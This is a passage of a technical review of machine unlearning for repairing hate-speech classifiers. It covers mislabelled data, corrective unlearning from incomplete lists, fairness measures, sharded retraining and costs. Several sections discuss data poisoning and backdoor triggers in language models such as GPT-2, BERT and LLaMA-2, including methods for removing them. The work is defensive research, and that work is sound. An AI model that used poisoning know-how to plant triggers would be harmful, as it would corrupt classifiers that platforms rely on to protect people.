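The ℓ₁-sparse method fine-tunes on the retain set with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Munba treats finding a compromise between the forgetting and retaining gradients as a bargaining problem. GDR adjusts the direction and size of the gradients to reduce conflict between them. DELETE trains the model on altered versions of its own outputs and is meant for forgetting whole classes. The test figure of 86.90 for Selective Synaptic Dampening on the forget set is probably a misprint, since it is identical to the adjacent figure.

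SalUn corrected nearly as many of the mislabelled sentences as the two-stage method, but it also flagged 42% of new harmless sentences about LGBTQ people, up from 4.5% for the biased model. A platform that adopted it would go from failing to protect the group to often silencing it. The two-stage method flagged 14%, which is much better but still about three times the biased model's rate.

GDR did almost as well as the two-stage method. Its error rate on new toxic sentences was 5.5 points higher, about one standard deviation of GDR's results over three runs. The two-stage method gave almost identical results each time, which is an advantage if it holds for other starting models. But the paper describes only one biased RoBERTa model, so the small spread is probably weak evidence of how the method would work on another.

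The method also requires choosing an adjacent set, which here was based on the group named in each sentence. For images, Cheng and colleagues also tried selecting the set automatically. They found the 20 nearest retained neighbours of each forgotten image in the model's internal representation, then took the 10% of retained images that appeared most often among those neighbours. They report results comparable to those with hand-defined groups. When they deliberately put 20% of the adjacent images in the remote set, training accuracy on adjacent images fell from 98.2% to 93.9%, but the forgotten images stayed forgotten. A similar neighbour search might work for posts, but nobody has tested it on the ToxiGen task.

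### Retraining and the missing baseline

Retraining without the mislabelled sentences did better than every method in the table. The retrained classifier labelled 8.58% of the forget set normal and classified 93.71% of adjacent training sentences correctly, compared with 11.95% and 88.88% for the two-stage method. It was also more accurate on new remote sentences, at 89.35% against 85.23%. The two-stage method forgot more than retraining on the two image tasks in the same comparison but not on ToxiGen, although Cheng and colleagues write that it consistently forgets more.

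The result also suggests that deletion can correct a classifier that has no correctly labeled examples of hate against a group. After the deletion, the classifier had still never been trained on a correctly labeled toxic sentence about LGBTQ people. It had been trained on toxic sentences about 12 other groups and harmless ones about LGBTQ people, and it apparently generalized from those. This may have been easier than it would be with real posts, because ToxiGen's sentences were all machine-generated in a similar style. This generalization also explains why fine-tuning on the retain set, which never touches the forget set, cut the error on new toxic sentences from 78% to 48%.

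The main reason to use the two-stage method is therefore speed. In the paper's timing comparison, it took 14.2 minutes, compared with 70.1 for retraining. But a developer who needs a fast method could more simply correct the labels of the forget set and continue training on it together with the retain set. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, because their "fine-tuning" baseline used only the retain set.

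The omission matters because the experiment has only two labels, so anyone who knows that "normal" is wrong for a sentence also knows that "toxic" is right. Training on the corrected label takes its largest steps on the sentences the classifier gets most confidently wrong, and smaller steps once they are fixed. It therefore needs neither a cap on the loss nor a second stage to undo the damage of gradient ascent. It also needs no extra data, since the two-stage method already uses all three sets. In the tests by Warnecke and colleagues, fine-tuning on corrected labels did about as well as their unlearning updates, though those tests used images and a different pattern of errors.

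Corrected-label training might still fail here. SalUn's usual procedure is close to it, since the random replacement label is the correct one in this task, and SalUn badly damaged the adjacent set. But SalUn changed only half of the weights and used the retained sentences differently, so its result doesn't show how a balanced mixture of corrected and retained sentences would perform. A fair comparison would give both methods the same sentences and computing time, and start from several separately trained biased models.

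Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the two-stage method handles entangled text better than most other unlearning algorithms, but not that a developer who knows the right labels should use an unlearning algorithm at all. The case for unlearning is stronger when a classifier has many labels and the developer knows only that the current label is wrong, because gradient ascent can lower the probability of that label without requiring the correct one.

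## Mislabelled and poisoned training text

Unlearning should be most likely to succeed against systematic mislabelling and planted triggers, because the failures they cause have a particularly clear source in the training set. In the ToxiGen experiment, every unlearning method received the full list of mislabelled sentences. But a developer working with real training data will usually have found only some of the bad posts, and the rest will keep reinforcing the same mistake.

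Testing can miss systematic mislabelling, such as repeatedly marking a coded insult as harmless, if the same annotators labelled both the training and test data.

An attacker can tamper with the training data to tie a trigger to one label. The trigger can be a phrase, as described earlier, or a single word or sentence pattern. Researchers call this kind of failure a backdoor and the manipulated data poisoned.

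### Repair from an incomplete list

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave the problem its name. Corrective unlearning means repairing the harm done by wrong or manipulated training data when the developer has found only part of that data. Let M be all the bad examples in the training data D, and let S be the ones she has found, which become the forget set. The found fraction is

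α = |S|/|M|.

The bad examples lower accuracy on some region of inputs, such as posts that contain a trigger or posts about one group. Goel and colleagues judge a repair by two figures, both measured on unseen examples:

- corrected accuracy, the share of inputs inside the affected region that the repaired model classifies correctly;
- retained accuracy, the same share for inputs outside it.

As in behaviour unlearning, the target is A(D∖M), the model retrained without any of the bad examples. Goel and colleagues compare methods by how large α must be for corrected accuracy to come close to that model's, for instance within 90% of it.

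When α is 1, removing S removes all of M, and retraining gives exactly the right model. When α is below 1, D∖S still contains (1 − α)|M| bad examples, and a retrained model can learn the same mistake from them, as in the earlier case of 60 known posts out of 300. Fine-tuning on the retain set has the same weakness, and so do methods such as SCRUB that use the retain set to protect accuracy.

The definition assumes that S is a random sample of M. That is reasonable if the developer found the mislabelled posts by checking a random part of the training data. If she searched for one slur, she found only those that contain it, and a repair based on them may not correct the errors caused by the others.

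### The image benchmark

Goel and colleagues tested two manipulations on photographs. In the trigger test, a small patch of white pixels made the classifier put any image into one particular class. In the confusion test, half of the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had the other class's label. The bad images made up 10% of the training data in the test with cats and dogs and 1% in the others. Goel and colleagues used a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a larger network for CIFAR-100, varied α from 0.1 to 1, and ran each test with three seeds.

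Retraining failed to remove the trigger even when 80 per cent of the poisoned images had been identified (α = 0.8). The poisoned images made up 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, so missing about 100 of them was enough to keep the trigger working. In the confusion test, retraining worked steadily better as α rose.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter mainly to the forget set, removed the trigger's effect when α was only 0.1. But it lowered retained accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did not help with the confused classes.

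To find out why, Goel and colleagues compared each weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the retain set. This ratio reached about 800 for a few weights in the trigger test but stayed below 200 in the confusion test. Apparently, a few weights can store the link between a fixed pattern and a label, whereas confusion between cats and dogs is spread more widely through the network. When annotators label hate against one group as normal, the error is more like confusion than a trigger, and the method also did poorly on the mislabelled ToxiGen sentences.

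Another test used medical scans with only two labels, which makes it the most similar to hate-speech detection. Retraining again failed until α was high. SCRUB, which had done poorly on CIFAR's trigger, worked well at low values of α. It pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set, and when there are only two labels, this pushes it towards the correct ones.

### Why a few missed examples can matter

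*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) adapted Selective Synaptic Dampening for triggers and cut its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The adapted version changes more and more weights until the model stops giving the forget set its bad labels.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) examines why a method that removes triggers can fail on other bad data. It attributes much of the difference to regularity, or how much the bad examples have in common. Regularity is low for random labelling errors, medium for labels swapped between two classes, and high for triggers. A model can relearn a trigger from a few missed examples because they all show the same link between trigger and label. It may also memorise a few missed random errors, but these don't affect other inputs. A developer can therefore tolerate some leftover random errors much more easily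 than leftover trigger examples.

Their own method, REM, accepts that the retain set contains missed bad examples and tries to control where the network stores what it learns from them:

1. Add new neurons, with random weights, to the trained network.
2. Make the original part of the network forget the found bad examples, using negative preference optimisation (NPO), a restrained form of gradient ascent. This step leaves out the retain set.
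3. Train the enlarged network on all the training data to restore its accuracy, while continuing to apply NPO to the original part. Each ordinary example passes through its own random selection of the new neurons, but all the found bad examples share one selection, which becomes the easiest place to store the bad pattern.
4. Delete the new neurons.

The table gives results for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad images. Each figure is an average over ten values of α and all three levels of regularity.

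| Method | Bad training images, judged by their right labels | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the found images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's poor average comes largely from the less regular errors, where it damaged the whole model. The first column covers only the bad training images, so unlike Goel and colleagues' corrected accuracy, it doesn't show how the model handles new images.

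Redirection may account for only a small part of REM's improvement over NPO alone. Schoepf and colleagues multiplied the two accuracies to get a combined score, which was 73.4 for REM and 56.4 for NPO alone. A version that kept NPO but replaced redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set scored 69.8, with a standard error of 1.9. Most of the gain therefore came from alternating forgetting with fine-tuning, which a developer could try on a text classifier without adding neurons. Schoepf and colleagues tested only images and suggest extending the comparison to other kinds of data.

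### Failures with the full list

Finding all the bad data doesn't guarantee that unlearning will work. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods the complete set of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining across all the kinds of poison tested.

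Their text experiments used the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They trained it to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. In one experiment the trigger was the word "Disney", which appeared in 355 of the 25,000 training reviews, all mislabelled. None of the six methods they tried removed this trigger.

Resetting and retraining the last three layers gave a test accuracy of 0% and a reported trigger success rate of 100%. The model had to write its verdict as a word, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that the reset ruined its ability to generate text. If so, the success rate probably counts any wrong answer as a success, and is better evidence that the model was broken than that the trigger survived. The test set also had only 58 reviews that mentioned Disney.

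The other text experiment was closer to a membership inference test. Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent some of the reviews, then measured whether the noise left a trace in the trained model. The noise hardly affects the model's predictions. With 2.5% of the reviews altered, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of reviews with unrelated noise, their test detected 14.3% of the altered reviews before unlearning. Perfect unlearning would have lowered this to 10%.

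| Method | Altered reviews detected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 14.4% | 88.8% |
| Fine-tuning with noise added to each step | 11.0% | 81.4% |
| SCRUB | 13.0% | 81.8% |
| Retraining | 10% expected | 88.5% |

The two methods that weakened the trace also lowered accuracy by about seven points. But the trace was already faint, and removing it matters more for deletion requests than for repairing a classifier's mistakes.

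Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that Selective Synaptic Dampening failed on their noise poison in images, although it had succeeded in Goel and colleagues' trigger test. They attribute the difference to their stronger attacks. Their experiments with simple linear models suggest that poison is hard to remove because it moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, and in directions nearly at right angles to the updates that clean examples produce. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore barely reverses the damage, so an effective repair has to train on the poisoned examples themselves. Training on them with corrected labels would do that, but it was not among the eight methods.

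Other results are less discouraging. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the developer has found all the poisoned images, reports that success varies considerably by attack type. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on real triggered examples can remove a backdoor from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. However, the method was unstable and often overcorrected, which greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

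### Triggers in hate-speech detection

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) tests trigger removal on hate speech, film reviews and news articles. The hate speech dataset is HSOL, a two-label collection of social media posts with 5,823 for training and 2,485 for testing.

They started from a side effect of gradient ascent. Lowering the probability of the attacker's label raises the probabilities of the other labels, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong answer, which they call trigger shifting. Suppose a two-label hate-speech classifier has learned to label hateful posts as harmless when they contain a certain phrase. Too much ascent could make the classifier flag harmless posts that contain the phrase.

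Their method, TICU, instead trains the classifier to give the same verdict with and without the trigger. A clustering program picks out suspicious training posts, and whatever those posts have in common serves as an estimate of the trigger. TICU inserts this estimate into clean posts and minimises

L_clean + λ₁[KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)] + λ₂[1 − cos(h, h′)] + λ₃‖θ − θ₀‖².

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean posts. The classifier's probabilities are p without the trigger and q with it, and h and h′ are the corresponding representations. The last term keeps the weights θ near θ₀, their values before the repair. Chapagain and colleagues set the three constants to 1, 0.1 and 0.05 throughout.

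They inserted the trigger into every test post and measured accuracy against the original labels. The table gives this triggered accuracy on HSOL for BERT and for LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 language model. The comparison method in each row is the strongest of the other unlearning methods.

| Model | Trigger | TICU | Strongest other method | Retrained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | rare word | 95.21% | 93.68% | 95.00% |
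| BERT | fixed phrase | 95.33% | 93.87% | 94.65% |
| BERT | unusual sentence structure | 74.65% | 74.35% | 74.77% |
| LLaMA-2 | rare word | 93.60% | 91.63% | 95.32% |
| LLaMA-2 | fixed phrase | 89.22% | 90.42% | 95.53% |
| LLaMA-2 | unusual sentence structure | 70.10% | 72.35% | 74.40% |

For BERT, TICU removed the effect of the first two triggers almost completely. With the third, it came within 0.12 points of the retrained model, but both models still misclassified about a quarter of the posts. The retrained BERT had never seen the poisoned examples, so its errors must come from the rewriting. Some of the rewritten posts may have lost their meaning, and others may be ordinary adversarial phrasings. Forgetting the poisoned examples won't help with either kind of post, although training on correctly labelled rewordings might help with the adversarial phrasings.

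On LLaMA-2 with the fixed-phrase trigger, TICU fell about six points short of retraining. Across all the models, datasets and triggers, it beat the strongest other method in 30 of 45 cases on the paper's main measure, the gap in triggered accuracy between the repaired model and the retrained one. Triggered accuracy combines hateful and harmless posts, so it doesn't measure how much hate would get through on a platform.

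At least one figure in the results looks wrong. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the paper reports that the fixed phrase still flipped 60.30% of eligible HSOL posts to the attacker's label, but also reports a triggered accuracy of 95.29%. Both figures could be correct only if fewer than 8% of the test posts were eligible, but the other results imply that about half were.

TICU also depends on finding the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how many poisoned posts the clustering program caught, so a poor result could come from the search or from the repair. The method needs clean training data too, and makes ten passes through it, compared with five in the original poisoned training. A developer with enough clean data and a classifier the size of BERT could retrain it instead.

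### Correcting the labels instead

Goel, Schoepf, Pawelczyk, Chapagain and their colleagues did not compare unlearning with the obvious alternative of correcting the bad examples' labels and training on them. Goel and colleagues explain that corrected data is often unavailable. That is less of a problem for hate speech, because a moderator can usually read a post and decide what its label should be.

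Correction also makes better use of an incomplete list, as the earlier example of 300 mislabelled posts showed. The same scoring rule, the share of similar training posts labelled hateful, works for any found fraction. If there are c correctly labelled hateful posts of some kind and m mislabelled ones, and the developer has found a fraction α of the mislabelled posts, the score for a new post of that kind is

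c/(c + (1 − α)m) after deleting them, and (c + αm)/(c + m) after correcting them.

Suppose a trigger has c = 0 and m = 500. Deleting 400 posts leaves 100, all still labelled harmless, so the score stays at zero. Deletion doesn't change the score while any poisoned post remains, much like retraining in Goel and colleagues' trigger test. Correcting 250 posts raises the score to a threshold of 0.5, and correcting 400 raises it to 0.8.

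A real classifier also uses the other words in a post, so these figures are only a guide. Correction can also overshoot, because once most training posts with the phrase are labelled "hateful", the classifier may start to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate. The developer should add harmless posts that contain the phrase, which would serve much the same purpose as TICU's pairs.

Text has a practical advantage over images because once the developer recognises a trigger phrase, a text search will find every training post that contains it, raising α to 1. Coded abuse and unusual sentence structures are harder to search for. Influence scores, clustering and searches for similar posts can suggest candidates for people to check. Goel and colleagues warn that finding the rest of the manipulated data may be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is subtle.

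The developer also has to estimate α, since she doesn't know how many bad posts there are. Suppose she has found 450 wrong labels by searching. She then checks 2,000 random posts and finds 12 wrong labels, 9 of which she already had. She estimates α as 9/12, or 0.75, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.95. Checking more random posts would narrow it, and every new error she found could go into the corrected data.

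There is little direct evidence for correction. Warnecke and colleagues' experiment with swapped image labels, described earlier, used the complete list of errors. A useful experiment for hate speech would be to mislabel a known set of posts, reveal between 10% and 100% of them, and compare unlearning with correction on new posts about the same group at each value of α.

Until someone runs that comparison, a developer who can read the bad posts and is able to retrain has good reason to try correction first. Unlearning may still help when she has found a few poisoned posts but can't identify the trigger. Selective Synaptic Dampening has the most encouraging result here, but that result is only on images, and the method reduced accuracy on everything else.

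## What a repair costs in accuracy, fairness and computing

Removing a trigger is not worthwhile if the classifier then gets many more ordinary posts wrong, or if its new mistakes are mainly on posts about one group. A developer should measure both kinds of damage, and the computing time needed for the repair and its tests, before releasing a repaired classifier.

### Accuracy on ordinary posts

A text classifier usually loses little accuracy on ordinary text if the repair training still includes ordinary data. In the earlier experiment on language inference, ELECTRA lost one percentage point this way. Turbal and colleagues trained a BERT hate-speech classifier with adversarial samples, and it was 2.3 points less accurate on ordinary posts than the one trained without them. That difference could be due to chance if they trained each model only once.

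Unlearning can do little damage on average, but most of the loss may be on posts like the forgotten ones. On ToxiGen, the two-stage method of Cheng and colleagues lowered the classifier's score by 0.4 points on new sentences about other groups and by 9.6 points on new harmless sentences about LGBTQ people.

### Robustness lost through deletion

Deleting training data can make an adversarially trained classifier more vulnerable to attack. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, adversarially trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They used the gradient update of Warnecke and colleagues to remove random samples of 2% to 10% of the training images, then ran three standard attacks. Accuracy under attack fell on both datasets, and they describe the loss as substantial.

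Adversarial training depends heavily on having enough examples around each point it protects. Zhao and colleagues tested images that had withstood an attack before the deletion, and found that the attack tended to succeed afterwards on those with few training images near them in the model's internal representation. Some of the lost robustness could also come from the update itself, which pushes the weights away from the deleted images. Comparing the updated model with one adversarially retrained on the remaining images would separate the two effects.

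Nobody seems to have run this test on a hate-speech classifier, but the loss could be larger there. Suppose a developer has made five adversarial phrasings from each of 2,000 posts, and the people who wrote 100 of those posts ask for them to be deleted. She would probably have to remove the 500 phrasings based on those posts as well. If those phrasings included most of her examples of one trick, the classifier could become vulnerable to it again while its clean accuracy stayed the same.

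Random deletion is also a mild test, because real requests are unlikely to be random. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) consider people who choose their requests to damage a model as much as possible. They prove that, in a simple learning problem, such people can do more harm if they see how earlier deletions changed the model or know what other people's data contains. For image classifiers, Cianfarani and Cohen chose deletions by Shapley value, which is an example's average contribution to performance when added to different subsets of the data. These deletions did clearly more damage than random ones.

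Deletion requests can damage a classifier even when nobody intends harm. If many members of an abused group leave a platform together and ask it to delete their posts, the classifier loses harmless posts that name the group, from which it learns not to treat the name as a sign of hate. Even a perfect unlearning algorithm would cause this damage, because a model retrained without the posts would have the same flaw.

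### Measuring fairness between groups

Most research on fair classification compares error rates or decisions across groups. For moderation, the groups are usually sets of posts that mention certain people, since a platform often doesn't know who wrote them. Let a be the posts that name one group and b all other posts. Three common measures are:

- demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts in both sets: Pr(flagged | a) = Pr(flagged | b);
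- equal opportunity, which requires it to catch the same share of hateful posts in both: Pr(flagged | hateful, a) = Pr(flagged | hateful, b);
- the gap in false-positive rates, which is the difference between the shares of harmless posts that it flags: Pr(flagged | harmless, a) − Pr(flagged | harmless, b).

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if it meets the second condition and its false-positive gap is zero. When it falls short, some researchers report the larger of the two gaps and others report the average, so readers can't compare figures from different papers without checking which measure each paper uses.

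In an invented example, a test set holds 1,500 posts that name a group and 9,500 that don't. Each kind includes 500 hateful posts, all of them reworded. The repair makes the classifier much better at catching these hateful posts.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught, both sets | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Harmless posts flagged, naming the group | 8% | 15% | 0% |
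| Harmless posts flagged, all others | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Accuracy on all posts | 91.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Demographic parity gap | 17.4 points | 28.2 points | 28.1 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| False-positive gap | 3 points | 9 points | 0 points |

Overall accuracy rises and equal opportunity holds throughout, but the false-positive gap triples. The classifier now flags 150 of every 1,000 harmless posts about the group, up from 80. Demographic parity is of little use here, because even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 28.1 points. A third of the posts that name the group are hateful, compared with about 5% of the others. To close that gap, a developer would have to let the classifier miss hate against the group or flag harmless posts about everything else.

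The test also needs enough harmless posts about each group. With only 100 per group, a measured rate of 15% has a margin of error of seven points, so the developer couldn't be confident that the rate had risen from 8%.

### Why a repair can widen the gap

Adding counterexamples can make a group's name a stronger sign of hate in the training data. Suppose 500 training posts name the group, and 200 of them are hateful. If the developer adds 300 reworded hateful posts about the group, the hateful share rises from 40% to 62.5%. Also adding 450 harmless posts that name the group would bring it back to 40%.

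In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues documented this kind of identity-term bias in a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Words such as "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in comments overall, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained them. The team reduced the bias by adding harmless text containing those words to the training data.

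Algorithms that try to remove such biases without new labels have worked less well. In 2021, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested several on toxic-language detectors and found limited success against biases linked to particular words and to African American English. They concluded that relabelling the biased data worked better than debiasing a model trained on it, which further supports correcting labels first.

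Fairness also varies widely between training runs. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models, from small BERT variants to DeBERTa-large, on Jigsaw's comments and on HateXplain, a set of social media posts. They compared posts that mention religion, race or gender with posts that don't, and reported the larger of the two equalized-odds gaps. Changing only the random seed moved this gap by up to 5 points on Jigsaw, and by 15 or more for several models on HateXplain. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, the gap ranged from 11 to 30 points while balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%.

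The six-point increase in the invented example could therefore be due to the random seed. A developer should train several copies with the repair and several without, then compare the average gaps. She shouldn't choose which copy to release by accuracy alone, because copies with nearly the same accuracy can treat groups very differently.

On Jigsaw, Baldini and colleagues found that fairness kept improving with more training data after accuracy had levelled off. They didn't see this on HateXplain, a much smaller dataset. They didn't test deletion, but the Jigsaw result suggests that removing data could reduce fairness before it reduces accuracy.

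Adjusting a trained classifier's scores can narrow gaps in error rates without retraining. On Jigsaw, one method that Baldini and colleagues tried cut BERT's gap from 18 points to 8 for posts that mention religion and from 20 to 11 for posts that mention Muslims, but the gap for posts that mention LGBT people stayed at 15. The adjustment took seconds or minutes on a laptop. Because it only transforms existing scores, it can't help where those scores fail to separate hateful posts from harmless ones.

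### What unlearning does to group gaps

Forgetting can widen or narrow the gaps between groups, and which it appears to do can depend on the measure used. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, trained a ResNet-18 to detect smiles on celebrities' faces, using data with about six times as many smiling women as smiling men. They tried to make the model forget the link between sex and smiling.

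| Method | Test accuracy | Change in demographic parity gap | Change in equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.2% | – | – |
| Retraining without the forget set | 92.3% | +30% | −2% |
| Gradient ascent | 50.9% | −97% | −98% |
| LoRA | 88.3% | +12% | −19% |
| SCRUB | 91.0% | −58% | +71% |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Gradient ascent scores best on both fairness measures, but its accuracy is about what guessing between two labels would give. A model that gives every face the same label treats men and women equally by both measures. The paper nevertheless ranks gradient ascent first on its combined score, and its abstract reports the 97% improvement with minimal loss of accuracy. SCRUB kept most of its accuracy but made the model fairer by only one measure. It brought the shares of men and women labelled as smiling closer together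 but made the errors more unequal.

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* that forgetting a whole group can amplify bias in the groups that remain. They used CLIP to sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men, then made it forget young women. The simplest method, which just disables the "young women" answer, widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 73 to 97 points.

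That figure includes the forgotten group, whose accuracy had fallen to zero by design. The published results imply that, after forgetting, accuracy rose from 92% to 93% on young men and from 26% to 97% on old women, and stayed at 45% on old men. The gap between the highest and lowest of these three therefore narrowed from 67 points to 52. A second method, which also adjusts the remaining answers, reduced it to 22 points.

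The narrower gap isn't evidence of a fairer classifier, though. Accuracy on old women rose because CLIP could no longer mistake them for young women, but it now labelled many young women as old. Those errors don't lower the accuracy on old women, because each group's accuracy is measured only on its true members. In moderation, the same mistake would be to report only how much hate the classifier catches and miss a surge in false positives.

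Ordinary deletion requests can affect fairness too. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, studied logistic regressions on three tables of personal records, including Adult, with race as the group. Their models included a penalty for unequal treatment:

[(1/(nₐn_b)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yᵢ = yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)]².

Here i indexes the nₐ people in one group and j the n_b people in the other, z is the model's score, and 1(yᵢ = yⱼ) is 1 if i and j have the same label and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when people with the same label get higher scores in one group than in the other.

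Most fast unlearning methods assume that the loss is a sum with a separate term for each example. A fairness penalty that compares pairs of people from different groups breaks this assumption. With 100 people in one group and 900 in the other, deleting one member of the smaller group removes 900 pairs. Oesterling and colleagues derived a single Newton step that accounts for the missing pairs. The resulting model closely matched the fairness of one retrained with the same penalty, and it was fairer than models produced by unlearning methods that ignored the penalty, whether the deletions were random or came from one group.

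Oesterling and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, in which deletions make a model worse for a group and lead more of its members to ask for deletion. But on the Adult dataset, the models trained without a fairness penalty became fairer as records from the minority group were deleted. They suggest that the deleted records may have been outliers. A developer can't assume that losing data about a group will hurt that group, so she has to measure the effect.

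The clearest account of how forgetting might reduce bias comes from an experiment with a different aim. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make image classifiers forget a class that they recognised mostly by a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, 99.5% of the training images in the forgotten class had the usual background, such as water behind a waterbird. Gradient ascent mainly weakened the models' reliance on the background, and accuracy rose on the few forgotten-class images with an unusual background, even though the models were supposed to forget the birds in them.

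Unlearning that weakens a cue but leaves the class partly recognisable fails someone who needs the class gone. In Waterbirds, a retrained model never chose the forgotten class, but after gradient ascent the model still classified 35% of that class's images correctly. Kwon and colleagues' method reduced this to 6.9%. The same side effect is useful to someone who wants to remove the cue. If a hate-speech classifier relies heavily on a group's name, unlearning hateful posts that contain the name might weaken that reliance first. Nobody has shown that this works on text, and the classifier could equally lose its ability to recognise hate against the group, as the ToxiGen results suggest for sentences that resemble one another.

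Forgetting can also reduce bias when that is the aim, as in the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Qiao and colleagues. But *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* reports that removing explicit content from image generators can amplify their existing biases.

### Retraining in shards

The best-known way to make exact retraining cheaper is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. As *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes it, the developer prepares for deletion before she trains anything:

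1. Divide the training data at random into n equal shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Let the n models vote on every new post.
4. To delete a post, return the one model that saw it to the copy saved before the post's slice, and train it again from there without the post.

On average, a single deletion requires repeating half of one model's training. With 20 shards, this takes 1/40 of the computation needed to train on all the data, but the platform has to run 20 models on each new post. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) makes the same point about language models, where running them can take more computation than is saved on deletion.

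Repairing a failure usually means changing many posts at once, which removes most of the benefit of sharding. If 60 bad posts are scattered at random over 20 shards, an expected 95% of the shards (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) contain at least one. Each affected model has to restart from the earliest bad post in its shard. If each shard has many slices and its model trains on each post once, the developer has to repeat about 69% of the full training, or about 93% with 300 bad posts.

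Sharding also spreads rare examples thinly. If 100 harmless posts name a certain group, each of the 20 models trains on about five of them, which may be too few to learn that the name isn't a sign of hate. The evidence on fairness is mixed. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) found SISA fairer than ordinary retraining on three datasets, but Oesterling and colleagues found its fairness highly variable and sometimes worse. They also cite a 2023 study by Koch and Soll in which SISA disadvantaged minority classes. Language models fine-tuned in shards to detect toxic text can also become less fair.

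### Is retraining too expensive?

Researchers often justify approximate unlearning by the amount of computing that retraining takes. For the largest language models, starting again would mean repeating months of training on a huge amount of text. But retraining a BERT classifier means repeating only the fine-tuning, from the same pretrained weights. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on HateXplain in ten minutes to an hour. Their large models, with 335 to 400 million parameters, took up to 24 hours on Jigsaw's much bigger collection.

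At this scale, unlearning may not even be faster. Aylapuram and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for ResNet-18 on three image datasets. The last column gives times for Chen and colleagues' method, which wasn't run on the face dataset.

| Data | Retraining | Gradient ascent | LoRA | SCRUB | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 222 | 299 | 233 | 237 | 249 |
| CIFAR-10 | 210 | 266 | 198 | 323 | 296 |
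| Celebrity faces | 1,310 | 80 | 1,024 | 741 | – |

Retraining was the fastest option on the birds and the second fastest, after LoRA, on CIFAR-10. The only large saving was on the faces, where gradient ascent took 80 seconds, but the resulting model did little better than guessing. The times for SCRUB are too low, at least on the faces. This version of SCRUB learns from a teacher trained only on the retain set, and the 741 seconds can't include training that teacher if that took as long as the retraining in the table.

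Unlearning does better on text. On ToxiGen, the two-stage method took 14.2 minutes, against 70.1 for retraining. But those times are for one run of each, and unlearning methods have settings that the developer must tune. Trying five settings would take 71 minutes, slightly longer than retraining. Retraining on corrected labels can normally reuse the original settings. Adversarial training also needs tuning, since the developer has to find a good mixture of old and new posts.

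Testing adds to the computing time. If the developer wants to see how much results vary across five separately trained classifiers, retraining takes 5 × 70 minutes, or nearly six hours. Unlearning takes about seven hours, because she needs four more original classifiers besides the one she has (about 280 minutes) and ten unlearning runs, five for tuning and five for the test (another 142 minutes). If she also wants to know how closely the results match a retrained reference model, she has to train several of those, and she could release one of them instead of an unlearned classifier.

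Both totals are small compared with the human work. If moderators spend 20 seconds on each of 2,000 posts to check labels and confirm that rewordings keep their meaning, they need about 11 hours. Neither faster unlearning nor SISA reduces that time.

A developer who receives a stream of deletion requests can tune an unlearning method once and use it many times, which strengthens the case for unlearning over retraining. Even so, retraining a classifier like the ToxiGen one every month to handle that month's requests would take about 14 hours of computing a year. Oesterling and colleagues report that their method was 2 to 20 times faster than retraining, but they used logistic regressions, which are quick to train anyway.

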